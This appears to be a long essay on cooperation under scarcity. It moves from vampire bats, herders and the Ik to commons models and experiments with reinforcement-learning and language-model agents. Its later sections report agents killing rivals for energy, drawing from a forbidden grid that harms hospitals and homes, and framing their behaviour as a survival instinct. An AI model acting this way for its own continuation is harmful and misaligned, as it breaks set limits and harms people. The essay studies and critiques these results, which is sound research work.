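Vampire bats form new food-sharing partnerships slowly. When Carter, Farine and colleagues (2020) put unfamiliar females together in *Development of New Food-Sharing Relationships in Vampire Bats*, few pairs began sharing food, and those that did had first groomed each other at an increasing rate. Grooming is less risky than giving away a meal, so a bat can use it to find out whether a partner responds before sharing food. Conditional cooperators that start this way take less risk than Axelrod's strategies, which must make a full cooperative move at the outset.

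Bats also become more selective when giving is dangerous. Carter, Wilkinson and Page (2017), in *Food-sharing vampire bats are more nepotistic under conditions of perceived risk*, placed a hungry bat in a lit cage on the floor, so donors had to leave the safety of their dark roost. Donations became smaller, rarer and more biased towards relatives. We would expect this if relatedness and reciprocity both matter. When c rises, the return from an unrelated partner may no longer make up for it, while helping a relative can still be worthwhile.

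The decisive experiment would make a bat unable to return food and then test whether its partners stop feeding it. Carter and Wilkinson wrote in 2013 that this experiment was still missing. Other animals need similar tests, as *Game theory in biology* cites a survey of animal societies that found firm evidence of reciprocity to be rare. The bats are good evidence that unrelated animals can maintain balanced exchanges of help even when helping involves a sacrifice, but weaker evidence that the threat of losing that help keeps the exchanges going.

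### Herders and the Ik

When a bat fails to feed, most of its roost-mates have usually eaten, but people who depend on the same land often go short together. In *Resource scarcity and antisocial behavior* (2014), Sebastian Prediger, Björn Vollan and Benedikt Herrmann studied such shared shortages by comparing herders from two areas of southern Namibia with a similar culture but different amounts of grazing. In an anonymous game played once, each participant could pay to destroy some of another person's money and got nothing in return. Herders from the area with poorer grazing were about twice as likely to do so.

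This game measures willingness to harm someone, which isn't simply the opposite of willingness to help. A herder might share with relatives and still want strangers to have less. The comparison also involves only two areas, which may differ in ways other than their grazing. Even so, the result is hard to square with the idea that hardship generally makes people kinder. One possible reason is that neighbours compete for the same grass, so a poorer neighbour with fewer animals leaves more of it for everyone else. (Grazing also depletes the pasture, which creates a further conflict.)

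The Ik of northern Uganda are the best-known example of a society that supposedly gave up on cooperation. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull lived among them in the mid-1960s, and in *The Mountain People* (1972) he described people who took food from the old and left small children to look after themselves. He saw this as a culture of selfishness. The linguist Bernd Heine, who worked with the Ik in the early 1980s, disputed much of Turnbull's account.

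Cathryn Townsend and colleagues re-examined how generous the Ik are in *Generosity among the Ik of Uganda* (2020). They used the dictator game, in which one person divides some money and the other cannot refuse the split. The Ik gave about as much as people elsewhere, who give about 28 per cent on average according to Christoph Engel's 2011 analysis of many such experiments. They gave more when the researchers framed the game in terms of Ik beliefs about sharing with people in need and about spirits that punish selfishness.

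Townsend and colleagues accept that Turnbull may have seen much selfishness, but point out that he was there during a severe famine. On their account, sharing returned when people again had something to share. That fits Hume's view that rules of justice lapse in a starving city, and the simulation's finding that sharing is unstable under high stress. It also suggests that the norms survived the famine. But nobody played the dictator game with the Ik in the 1960s, so the comparison is between one observer's disputed account and experiments done half a century later. The game also involves giving away an experimenter's money, which doesn't show whether people would share the last of their food.

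### A peak, or a difference between kinds of shortage?

For cooperation to peak at moderate scarcity, it would have to decline both as food becomes plentiful and as it becomes desperately short. The Ik provide some support for a decline in famine. Neither these field studies nor the simulation shows a decline in times of plenty. In the simulation, sharing under low stress stays roughly where it started. Adult vampire bats find food on about 93 per cent of nights, a higher rate than any the simulation covered, yet they feed chosen partners.

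The two foragers show why the average amount of food is a poor guide. Keep each one's chance of finding food at 0.5 and change only how their luck is related. These are the chances that each survives the day if the lucky one gives away half:

| How their luck is related | Need of 0.4 | Need of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Both succeed or both fail | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Independent | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Exactly one succeeds | 1.00 | 0.00 |

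Food is equally scarce in every case, and without sharing the chance of survival is always 0.50. Sharing can guarantee survival, guarantee death or make no difference, depending on whether people fail to find food at different times and whether one person's find is enough for two.

The evidence fits this explanation better than it fits a peak. Vampire bats usually fail on different nights, and a full bat can spare a meal. In Namibia poor grazing affects a whole area, and among the Ik the famine left few people with anything to give. But these cases differ in much more than the kind of shortage, including the species and what the researchers measured. Andras and colleagues came closer to isolating one feature of shortage by varying uncertainty separately from average payoffs, but relatives living close together may have contributed to their result. A better test among people would give two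 groups the same average income and make members' bad days coincide in only one group.

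## Learning agents that harvest a shared resource

Agents that share a fish stock can affect its size and may cause the shortage themselves, whereas the foragers in the sharing simulations couldn't affect how much food there was. Suppose five agents fish a lake that starts with 100 tons of fish, the most it can hold, and whatever they leave doubles by the next month, up to that limit. If each takes 10 tons, 50 remain and the stock returns to 100. If one takes 30 while the others take 10 each, only 30 remain and the next month starts at 60. The agents can then take only 6 tons each without shrinking the stock further.

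Each extra ton an agent takes reduces the next month's stock by two tons. An agent alone on the lake therefore does better by leaving that ton if it has a better than even chance of still being there next month. When five agents share the loss equally, the one that took the extra ton loses only 0.4 tons.

In the example, the greedy agent gains 20 tons. To refill the lake, the five must then catch 10 tons the next month instead of 50. If they share that cut equally, each gives up 8 tons, which leaves the greedy agent 12 tons ahead and each of the others 8 tons behind. Emptying the lake is less attractive. If the others take 10 tons each, one agent can take the remaining 60, but there will be nothing left to catch. Holding back brings 10 tons a month, or 10/(1 − w) in total, which is more than 60 if w is above 5/6. A selfish agent may therefore have good reason to preserve the lake and still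 overfish it.

Retaliation is also harder here than in a two-player game, because an agent that responds to overfishing by overfishing hurts everyone who held back as much as it hurts the culprit.

The ecologist Garrett Hardin thought that such problems would end badly without outside control. "Freedom in a commons brings ruin to all," he wrote in *Science* in 1968. *Tragedy Revisited* (2018), also in *Science*, notes that the political scientist Elinor Ostrom and others challenged his emphasis on property rights and government regulation. Ostrom studied pastures, fisheries and irrigation systems that their users had managed for generations. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she listed conditions that the lasting ones shared. They had clear limits on who could use the resource. Users, or people answerable to them, monitored what others took. Graduated sanctions started small and rose with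 repeated or serious offences. Most of the people bound by the rules could take part in changing them.

Some resources don't need any of this. In the model of Dasgupta, Mitra and Sorger (2016), in *Harvesting the Commons*, users with open access harvest at the best rate for the group if the population is small relative to the costs of harvesting. The tragedy appears when the population is large relative to those costs. (A computing queue that AI agents flood with jobs is also a commons, although it doesn't need time to regrow.)

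### When the resource changes the game

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the payoff for each combination of moves is fixed. Weitz, Eksin and colleagues (2016), in *An oscillating tragedy of the commons in replicator dynamics with game-environment feedback*, modelled a population in which behaviour changes the resource and the state of the resource changes the payoffs. Let x be the share of cooperators, and let θ be how strongly a cooperator restores the resource divided by how strongly a defector damages it. The resource improves when θx is greater than 1 − x. If θ is 2, this means more than a third of the population has to cooperate.

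*Spatial interactions and oscillatory tragedies of the commons* (Lin and Weitz, 2019) describes how cooperation and defection can cycle if defection does better when resources are plentiful and cooperation does better when they are depleted. Defectors spread while resources are plentiful and deplete them. Cooperators then do better and restore the resources, which allows defectors to return.

This depends on cooperation being more profitable than defection when the resource is depleted. For example, fish might become so rare that boats spend more on fuel than they earn from fishing heavily. If heavy fishing is still profitable on a depleted lake, defectors remain and the lake stays depleted.

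The low points of the cycle are also dangerous. In *Limit Cycles Analysis and Control of Evolutionary Game Dynamics with Environmental Feedback* (2022), the population converges to a cycle on the boundary of the model, so each swing comes closer to complete depletion. The equations always allow a recovery, but a real fish stock might die out. In the spatial model of *Coevolutionary game dynamics with localized environmental resource feedback* (2024), however, an equilibrium replaces the oscillation when the resource renews quickly enough.

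In Georgia Tech's *Game Theory Shows How Tragedies of the Commons Might be Averted*, Weitz concludes that a small group of cooperators can, over time, improve conditions for everyone. This is true of the recovery phase, but in the oscillating case the recovery also makes defection advantageous again.

Hilbe, Šimsa and colleagues (2018), in *Evolution of cooperation in stochastic games*, found a more hopeful result with a resource that responds differently. Their players move between a rich game and a poor one, and are in the rich game only if everyone cooperated in the previous round. In the prisoner's dilemma version, helping costs c in both games but gives the partner b₁ in the rich game and a smaller benefit, b₂, in the poor one. A defector therefore loses from both the partner's response and the move to the poorer game.

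To see how this works, suppose that c = 1, b₁ = 1.8 and b₂ = 1.2, and that both players use win-stay, lose-shift in a very long game. If one defects, both defect in the next round and then return to cooperating. These are a player's total points over the three rounds:

| Game | Cooperates throughout | Defects once |
|---|---|---|
| Always rich | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Always poor | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Rich only after mutual cooperation | 2.4 | 2.0 |

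Defecting pays in either game alone, but not when it moves the players from the rich game to the poor one. Hilbe and his colleagues found in simulations that populations could move quickly towards full cooperation even when neither game produced much cooperation on its own. The effect was largest for intermediate values of b₁, because the double loss is too small to deter defection when b₁ is too low, and players cooperate in the rich game anyway when it is high.

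In the model of Weitz and colleagues, a rich environment tempts players to defect, whereas in Hilbe's it is a reward that players lose as soon as one of them defects. In most fisheries the feedback is weaker and slower, since one boat's extra catch is hard to notice. Knowing the state of the resource doesn't always help cooperation. In *The effect of environmental information on evolution of cooperation in stochastic games*, Kleshnina, Hilbe and colleagues (2023) found that some games allow cooperation only if players have precise information about the environment, while others produce the most cooperation when players have none.

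### Agents that learn from reward

The players in these models already know how to carry out their strategies. Two DeepMind experiments in 2017 instead used reinforcement learners, which start by acting at random and become more likely to repeat actions that lead to reward. Each agent learned only from its own rewards and treated the others as part of its surroundings. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) describes this as a kind of bounded rationality, because the agents don't reason about what others are learning.

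In the game Gathering, two agents earned a point for each apple they collected. Each could also fire a beam, and two hits removed the other agent from the game for a while. Firing earned no points, but removing the other agent let the shooter collect apples without competition. The researchers varied how quickly apples reappeared and how long a hit agent stayed out, then trained the agents for 40 million steps. Agents fired more when apples were scarcer and when hits removed the other agent for longer.

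In Gathering, even the most patient agents didn't learn to attack when apples reappeared faster than one agent could collect them. This resembles Hume's point that nobody bothers with property when there is more than enough for everyone. But the agents' behavior didn't affect how fast apples reappeared, so the game tests how agents respond to scarcity, not whether they avoid creating it.

Giving more weight to future rewards favors cooperation in Axelrod's calculations, but it made agents in Gathering more aggressive, because the benefit of removing a rival comes later. Agents with larger neural networks were also more aggressive in Gathering, probably because aiming at a moving rival is harder to learn than collecting apples. In Wolfpack, where two wolves earned more by catching prey together, larger networks made agents more cooperative. The effect of limited ability on cooperation therefore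 depends on whether cooperating or defecting is harder to learn.

*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) describes the other experiment, a commons game in which regrowth depended on how many apples the agents left unharvested. At each step, an apple had a 10 per cent chance of reappearing if more than four others remained nearby, a 1 per cent chance if one or two remained, and no chance if none did. An agent playing alone learned to harvest sustainably, as one would expect from the arithmetic for a sole owner.

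For about the first 900 episodes, the agents were too unskilled to deplete the apples, which stayed plentiful. They then became so good at collecting that they stripped the map of apples about halfway through each episode. At worst, they collected less than half as many as when acting at random. After about 1,500 episodes, they began using a beam that removed another agent for 25 steps. The harvest recovered to slightly above its original level because fewer agents were collecting at any one time. When the researchers disabled the beam, the agents harvested much less sustainably.

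Firing the beam can save the apples, but it isn't cooperation as defined here, because an agent fires to get more apples for itself and others benefit only from having one less competitor. By late in training, an agent did better by using the beam whatever the others did, even though average rewards would have been highest if seven agents had not used it.

When only one of twelve agents had the beam, it guarded a small territory, harvested it sustainably and earned more than the others, who generally exhausted the rest of the map. Walls with a single entrance made territories easier to defend, and rewards became less equal. On a map where one walled region was richer, the first agent to learn to exclude others kept its advantage. These results partly support Ostrom's emphasis on boundaries. Her boundaries determine which group may use a resource, and the group's members still have to restrain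 one another. A boundary around a single agent removes that problem by turning the commons into private property.

### Language models on the lake

The first large test with language models was GovSim, which Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse*. Five copies of the same model shared the 100-ton lake for up to 12 months. Each month they chose their catches privately, saw what everyone had taken and then discussed it. If the stock fell below 5 tons, it never recovered. Two other scenarios applied the same growth rule to grass on a shared pasture and to clean water in a river that factories polluted.

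Each model played 15 runs, five in each scenario. These five models completed all 12 months at least once:

| Model | Runs that lasted 12 months | Average months survived |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 9.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 46.7% | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40.0% | 6.6 |
| Qwen-110B | 20.0% | 4.5 |
| GPT-4 | 6.7% | 3.9 |

The other eight models in the main results never did, and most of them exhausted the resource in the first month.

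Piatti and colleagues attribute such early collapses to models' inability to work out the long-term effects of what they take. In separate tests of models choosing a catch alone, even the best chose a sustainable amount at most 30 per cent of the time. Models that did better on these tests also sustained the resource for longer. Selfishness alone doesn't explain the collapses well, because agents that empty the lake in the first month get an average of 20 tons each, while taking 10 tons a month for a year would bring them 120.

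Agents based on the four most successful models overused the resource by 22 per cent more when they could not talk to each other. In most conversations, they agreed on limits at or below the sustainable amount. Survival also rose by an average of four months when the researchers told agents how much everyone could take before the resource began to shrink. Piatti and colleagues present this as "universalization", the moral habit of asking what would happen if everybody did the same. But the message also spared the agents a calculation they might have got wrong, which may explain the improvement.

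The instructions avoided encouraging either greed or cooperation, so any restraint could reflect self-interest or what the models had learned in training. In a more direct test of self-interest, a newcomer told to maximize its own profit and ignore the others' welfare joined four GPT-4o agents after three months. The share of runs that lasted 12 months fell from 53.3 to 33.3 per cent, and catches became much less equal. In one successful run, the newcomer took a large amount at first, then cut back after the others discussed it.

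GovSim automatically gives agents perfect monitoring, but no formal way to punish anyone except by talking. Only about 1 per cent of their remarks excused someone's behaviour or threatened or imposed a penalty.

### Norms in harsh and rich lakes

*The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) added punishment and shared rules. Ten agents chose how much effort to put into fishing, and each had to eat a fixed amount per round. They didn't receive a formula for how effort affected their payoffs. They could see others' efforts and results, deduct points from someone they thought had broken the rules, and vote on a community policy. A run counted as a collapse if the fish ran out or an agent starved.

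Each lake could hold at most 300 fish. The harsh lake had a growth rate of 0.2 and could produce at most 15 fish per round, or 1.5 per agent. The rich lake had a growth rate of 0.6 and could produce at most 45 fish per round, or 4.5 per agent. Agents started with an altruistic motto, such as preserving the lake for future generations, or a selfish one, such as maximizing their catch while fish were abundant. Seven models played, and each run lasted at most 50 rounds.

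In the harsh lake, groups of Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o lasted longer with altruistic mottos. Smaller models collapsed early whichever motto they had. In the rich lake, selfish mottos often helped the smaller models, because altruistic agents sometimes caught too little to feed themselves. DeepSeek-R1 lasted significantly longer in the rich lake than every other model and often reached round 50, especially when its agents started with selfish mottos. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o lasted about 30 rounds with either motto.

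DeepSeek-R1's selfish starts are the best evidence here for the thesis, since nobody told those agents to care about the group. But every prompt described the agent as a villager in a community with a shared policy, and the model's training may also have inclined it to cooperate. The evidence from the harsh lake is also less clear than the pattern suggests, because there were only ten runs per condition and the only two models that differed significantly were GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B.

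In the published examples from the rich lake, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o both first proposed maximum effort. DeepSeek-R1's proposal had fallen to 60 per cent by round 10, and GPT-4o's by round 30. By round 50, DeepSeek-R1 was proposing penalties for effort outside a strict range, and contributions from richer villagers to support two who were at risk.

Gupta and colleagues then ran three of the models without some of these ways of coordinating. Groups with neither voting nor information about others' success lasted an average of 16.2 rounds. Adding only the information raised the average to just 17.6, while adding only voting raised it to 27.1. Voting groups with selfish mottos lasted 38.2 rounds. The information probably helped so little because the most successful fisher is often the one overfishing, so copying success spreads the behaviour that empties the lake. The gain from voting supports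 Ostrom's condition that users should help make their own rules.

The evidence on punishment is weaker. Cooperation declined faster after the researchers switched punishment off, but they tested this with simple rule-following agents, not language models. Their parameter list sets the punisher's cost at zero, which removes the temptation to leave enforcement to others. The penalty was also a fixed amount, so the study didn't test whether graduated sanctions work better.

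### Laws that the agents write

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) describes a successor to GovSim in which five agents could make binding laws. They could propose a law as a short computer program, see a test of what it would do, and pass it by majority vote. Laws could limit catches, fine agents, move savings between them or expel a member. The new version also added a survival threshold: each agent needed 7 tons a month and died if its catch and savings fell short.

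Eight models played 40 runs in total for each condition. They included Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Mistral Large 3, but not the strongest models available by then. These are the shares of runs that lasted 12 months without anyone starving:

| Lake's capacity | Sustainable catch at the end | Five agents need | Without laws | With laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 100 | 50 | 35 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
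| Falls to 65 | 32.5 | 35 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Falls to 56 | 28 | 35 | 0.0% | 2.5% |

Laws seemed to help only when fish were plentiful, and that improvement was no longer statistically significant after Rehm corrected for six comparisons. These figures are hard to compare with the 2024 results because the experiment added a need for food. But nearly half the groups without laws failed on a lake that could easily feed everyone, so the ordinary problem was still not trivial for newer models.

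The poorest lake could eventually feed exactly four agents. Agents often proposed expelling someone, but voters passed only 1.6 per cent of the expulsion laws whose test results showed who would be expelled, compared with 35.4 per cent of catch limits. Expulsion reduces the number of harvesters, much as the beam did for the reinforcement learners. But any reinforcement learner could fire the beam alone, whereas expulsion required a vote that included the agents at risk.

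Rehm tested what influenced these votes by changing only how he presented a law. Voters approved an expulsion 8.3 per cent of the time when they were told who would be expelled, and 54.7 per cent when it would take effect only in a later round. Most knew they were voting for a removal, since two-thirds mentioned it when explaining their votes on the delayed version. In a separate experiment, Rehm told voters that removal required a documented violation, public evidence and a prior warning, none of which the law provided. Approval of removing another agent fell by 28 percentage points, compared with 10 points when voters learned that the removed agent would die. Graduated sanctions reflect a reluctance to go straight to the harshest penalty, and these models apparently share some of that reluctance, although Rehm didn't test whether such sanctions preserve the lake.

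Instructions about what to value had an even larger effect. On the poorest lake, agents voted for their own removal 34 per cent of the time with no note, 91 per cent with a note stressing their duty to the community and 2.5 per cent with a note instructing them to act in their own interest. An expelled agent can't get anything back later, so repeated meetings give it no selfish reason to agree to leave. Agents rarely did so when instructed to act in their own interest, as we would expect if this kind of sacrifice depends on values that someone has supplied.

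On the poorest lake, giving groups either more time to reason or some savings raised the share of runs without starvation from 2.5 to 27.5 per cent. All 11 successful groups with extra reasoning expelled someone, while ten of the 11 with savings kept all five members. The savings were 100 tons in a common treasury, which agents could distribute only by passing a law. That could cover the final shortfall of 7 tons a month for 14 months, longer than the whole run. Yet in about two-thirds of the runs with a treasury, the lake collapsed early or no agents were left at the end.

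## Language-model agents that pay for every token

Extra reasoning helped some of Rehm's groups avoid starvation, and it used up none of their fish. An agent faces a harder choice when all its reasoning uses up the resource that keeps it running. Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026) built a small economy around this constraint in *The Energy Society*.

Five language-model agents each start with a stock of energy and lose some whenever they generate text. Every day, each agent recommends an action to every agent, itself included, and then chooses its own action. It can attempt a job, which is a multiple-choice exam question, donate energy to another agent, or idle. A correct answer earns 200, 500 or 800 units, depending on difficulty, and agents that solve the same job split the reward. An agent that runs out of energy shuts down, and restarts only if another agent donates energy to it.

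New jobs arrive every day, no matter how many the agents attempted the day before, so the agents can't deplete their source of income. Sharing a renewable resource is harder, and *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) notes that most language-model groups fail to preserve one.

Each call to a model costs

C = k × T × S^α,

where T is the number of tokens it generates, including its reasoning, and S is its size in billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Hansen and colleagues set k to 0.015 and α to 0.5. A call that generates 1,000 tokens therefore costs a model of size 4

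0.015 × 1,000 × √4 = 30 units,

and a model of size 9 pays 45. A job worth 500 units covers about 16,700 tokens from the smaller model and 11,100 from the larger one.

### Two goals

The economy ran for 30 rounds with 12 jobs a round, and Hansen and colleagues repeated it with five random seeds, so that different jobs came up. In one version, the instructions told each agent to maximize its own energy. In the other, they told it to maximize the total energy of all the agents. Donations are shown as a share of each agent's actions:

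| Model | Size | Rounds active, own energy | Rounds active, group's energy | Donations, own energy | Donations, group's energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-E4B | 4 | 30.0 | 23.8 | 0% | 29% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 4 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 0% | 3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4 | 30.0 | 28.8 | 0% | 9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 | 14.0 | 19.2 | 0% | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9 | 5.2 | 10.4 | 0% | 0% |

No agent donated under the individual goal. Under the group goal, the two largest models received 59 donations over the five runs, while no other agent received more than three. Some donors ran out of energy. Gemma shut down at least once in two of the five runs and Qwen3.5-4B in one, though neither did under the individual goal.

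The donations appeared when the experimenters gave the agents a cooperative goal, so that goal did not emerge from the experiment. But the agents with the individual goal also had little to gain from donating. Foragers who share run short on different days, but in the Energy Society the same two agents always ran short. The three small agents never did, so they never needed a favour in return. The large ones would also have struggled to return one, since Qwen3.5-9B earned only 0.38 units for every unit it spent. A self-interested agent would therefore have refused to help them. A better test of reciprocity would use agents of equal ability and make each of them fail occasionally at random.

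The donations probably didn't serve the group's goal either. A donation only moves energy from one agent to another, so it raises the total only if the receiver then earns more than it spends. With the group goal, Qwen3.5-9B earned 0.36 units per unit spent. At that rate, a receiver would earn 36 units by spending 100 donated ones. Unless being active counts as a benefit in itself, these gifts aren't cooperation as defined here, because the benefit was smaller than the giver's loss.

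The large models ran short mainly because they wrote so much. With the individual goal, Qwen3.5-9B spent about 451 units a round and Gemma about 127. At their prices, that is about 10,000 tokens for Qwen and 4,200 for Gemma.

### Changing one rule at a time

In one variant, Hansen and colleagues set α to zero, so that every model used the same amount of energy per token. This also cut energy use sharply, to 15 units per 1,000 tokens. No agent shut down and none donated, even with the group goal. The donations in the original version were therefore rescues from shutdown, and the group goal didn't lead agents to share energy more generally.

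Another variant removed all memory of earlier rounds. With the group goal, Gemma still spent 16 per cent of its actions donating and Qwen3.5-4B spent 10 per cent. These agents couldn't see who had helped whom, so they can't have been repaying favours. (With the individual goal, one agent donated in about 1 per cent of its actions.)

Halving the number of jobs from 12 to 6 changed less than Hansen and colleagues expected. With the individual goal, the three small models stayed active throughout and no agent donated. With the group goal, Gemma donated in 24 per cent of its actions and shut down in three of the five runs. But the shortage was mild. There were still six jobs for five agents, and the jobs were worth 3,000 units a day, while the agents together had been using about 1,150. The agents couldn't solve the jobs using little enough energy. Having fewer jobs to choose from even saved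 them some energy, because they used fewer tokens deciding what to do.

Without the daily discussion, agents chose the same job more often. These collisions rose from 12.8 to 21.0 per run with the individual goal and from 8.6 to 21.4 with the group goal. Yet with the individual goal, four of the five agents earned more for each unit they spent, and Qwen3-8B lasted 27.2 rounds on average instead of 14.0. Conversation had helped GovSim's agents to limit their catches, but they didn't have to pay for it. In this experiment, discussion improved coordination but still seems to have cost most agents more than it was worth. As in the theory of costly computation, a charge can discourage useful thinking as well as harmful thinking.

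Hansen and colleagues also let agents pay 10 units to sabotage a job, which made it worthless to anyone who attempted it. Only Qwen3-8B did so, four times in all, and only with the individual goal. The rarity of sabotage is weak evidence of restraint, because sabotage used up the agent's action for the day and the saboteur had to guess which of the 12 available jobs a rival would choose. Agents found cheaper ways to look after themselves in the discussion. With the individual goal, they more often recommended the same job to several others while avoiding it themselves, and they sometimes asked for donations.

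The experiment can't show whether either kind of behaviour would last. It didn't copy successful agents or replace failed ones, so there was no selection over generations. All the agents in a run also had the same goal, so no selfish agent could exploit a group of donors. The models were small, 30 rounds is a short time for a relationship to develop, and with only five runs per version, chance could have had a large effect on the results.

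### Agents with no stated goal

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, based their simulation on Sugarscape, a 1996 model in which simple agents gather food on a grid. In their version, moving uses 2 units of energy, staying still uses 1, and an agent that runs out dies. Agents can gain 50 units by collecting food, use 150 to reproduce, send messages, share energy, or kill a nearby agent and take what it has. The researchers explained these rules to the agents but did not tell them to survive or to help each other.

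When food was plentiful, agents reproduced and shared without being told to. In a long simulation with at most 60 agents, GPT-4o shared often and attacked occasionally, while GPT-4.1 mini reproduced often and shared little. Gemini 2.5 Flash shared less when it attacked more.

Masumori and Ikegami give attack and sharing rates by model only for the most extreme scarcity. Two agents started next to each other with 20 units each and no food anywhere. In half of the tests, the instructions included one more sentence, which told the agent that it was a player in a simulation game. These are the shares of trials in which agents attacked or shared:

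| Model | Attacked | Shared | Attacked, "game" | Shared, "game" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 0% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 16.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 83.3% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.0% | 0% | 50.0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

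Neither agent could gain from cooperating in these trials. An agent that stays still lasts about 20 steps, and one that kills the other at the start can last about 40. A gift of 5 units gives the receiver five more steps and takes five from the giver, so b equals c. The situation resembles Hume's shipwreck, where he expects the ordinary rules to lapse. The trials can show what a model does in a hopeless situation, but not whether scarcity destroys cooperation that would have benefited both sides.

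Masumori and Ikegami conclude that larger models are more aggressive. The table gives limited support for this, since GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked. Every rate is a multiple of one-sixth, which suggests only six trials per model. If so, the extra sentence reduced GPT-4o's attacks from five trials to one, and a difference that large would arise by chance about 8 per cent of the time.

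If that sentence did have an effect, the effect matters for the question of self-interest, because the sentence changed no payoff. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that GPT-4o attacked out of a genuine survival instinct, which the game framing weakened. But an agent that wanted to last longer would have had the same reason to attack in both versions. The result is at least as consistent with GPT-4o playing whatever role the description suggested.

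Another of their tests casts doubt on whether Gemini 2.5 Pro has a stable survival instinct. The researchers told agents to fetch treasure from beyond a poison zone and warned them that the poison would soon kill them. GPT-4o complied in only a third of trials. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had killed for energy in half of its trials, walked into the poison every time.

### Scarce, moderate and abundant conditions

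Mohammadi and Yavari (2025) compared three levels of scarcity more systematically in *Survival at Any Cost?*. Four copies of the same model each needed 12.5 units of power to last 13 turns. They could draw up to 5 units at a time from a shared battery, transfer power to each other if they met at a certain table, or take 10 units from a forbidden grid. The researchers told the models that survival was their main goal, but also that using the grid would harm people by taking power from hospitals and homes.

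In the abundant condition, each agent started with 30 units and the battery held another 30. In the moderate condition, both figures were 15. No agent needed more power in either of these conditions. In the scarce condition, both figures were 10, which left each agent 2.5 units short, and the battery held exactly enough for all four if they shared it equally.

The researchers tested 11 models, with ten runs per condition. These five show the range, with the average number of times per run that a group used the forbidden grid:

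| Model | Abundant | Moderate | Scarce | Agents that survived when scarce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.7 | 34.3 | 36.0 | 100% |
| o4-mini | 26.6 | 30.8 | 34.2 | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 19.7 | 27.6 | 31.3 | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 7.9 | 5.9 | 8.4 | 92.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 45.0% |

Some models, including the top three in the table, used the grid more under scarcity. But those three already used it about 20 times or more per run when they had over twice the power they needed. Need can't explain most of that use, and neither can self-interest if an agent only wants to last 13 turns.

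Agents almost never transferred power. The highest average for any model was 1.6 transfers per run, and most models made none. Transfers weren't necessary in any condition, though Mohammadi and Yavari see their rarity as a striking lack of cooperation. The scarce condition required agents to limit how much they took from the battery. Claude's groups rarely used the grid, and fewer than half of their agents survived. If two agents take 5 units each, they empty the battery and the other two die, which would give a survival rate of 50 per cent. The extra 2.5 units each would have been no use to the agents that took them, so this looks more like miscalculation or excessive caution than a selfish gain.

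Mohammadi and Yavari then supplied a reason to give, as had been done in the Energy Society, by telling two of the models that they felt guilt after using the grid and satisfaction after giving or receiving power. Qwen 2.5 72B had made no transfers before. It now made 19.4 per run in the abundant condition, where nobody needed help, but only 9.6 in the moderate condition and 1.9 in the scarce one. Gemini 2.0 Flash showed no such decline, making between 4.1 and 5.5 transfers in every condition.

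A later experiment seems to show cooperation peaking at moderate scarcity. Pasichnyk (2026), in *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, put 16 Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents on a grid and varied how much food each needed per turn. They completed 11 or 12 trades when they needed 2 units, 12 at 4 units, 29 at 5, 16 at 6 and 8 at 7. Except at the lowest level, each figure comes from a single run. The drop at 7 units can be explained by the length of the game, which lasted 20 turns instead of about 60 because the agents died so fast. Attempts to trade made up 9.5 per cent of their actions, more than at any other level, so scarcity seems to have shortened the agents' lives without making them less willing to trade.

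The evidence from newer models is even weaker. In *The agents, they just want to talk*, the blogger snats describes informal runs from September 2026 in which five GPT-5.6 agents shared a pool of tokens and were told to live as long as possible. In one run, the agents raced for the pool but later left each other notes and tried to collaborate. In another run, they had fewer tokens and had to sign their messages, and one agent took 1,750 tokens from another. Knowing who the others are usually helps reciprocity, but here an agent also needed a name in order to steal. The two runs differed in several ways, so we cannot tell what changed the agents' behavior.

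### Scarcity, or human stories about scarcity?

Masumori and Ikegami think their agents learned to act this way from human writing, which is full of reasoning about survival. Pasichnyk likewise compares a model's training text to "genetic memory". An agent might therefore attack because attacking benefits it or because starving characters in stories often attack, and the two explanations can predict the same behaviour.

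Researchers have argued in a simpler setting about whether models are only reproducing published findings. In an experiment by Ariel Flint Ashery and colleagues, pairs of models earned points if they both chose the same word, and whole populations came to agree on one word. In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) gave the rules to 14 models and asked whether they recognized the set-up. Most identified a coordination game and correctly answered that the best move after a match was to repeat it. The models in the original experiment could therefore have reached agreement by reproducing published findings.

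Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) replied that recognizing the game doesn't let a model predict which word will win. A small group of agents committed to a different word could also overturn an established one, which shouldn't happen if models just repeat the textbook move. This is a good defence of their experiment, where no word is better than another, but it helps less with games that have well-known results. Flint Ashery and colleagues acknowledge that in informal tests with the ultimatum game, most models gave the existing literature as the basis for their choices. Survival experiments have the same weakness, because people have written a great deal about what happens when food runs out.

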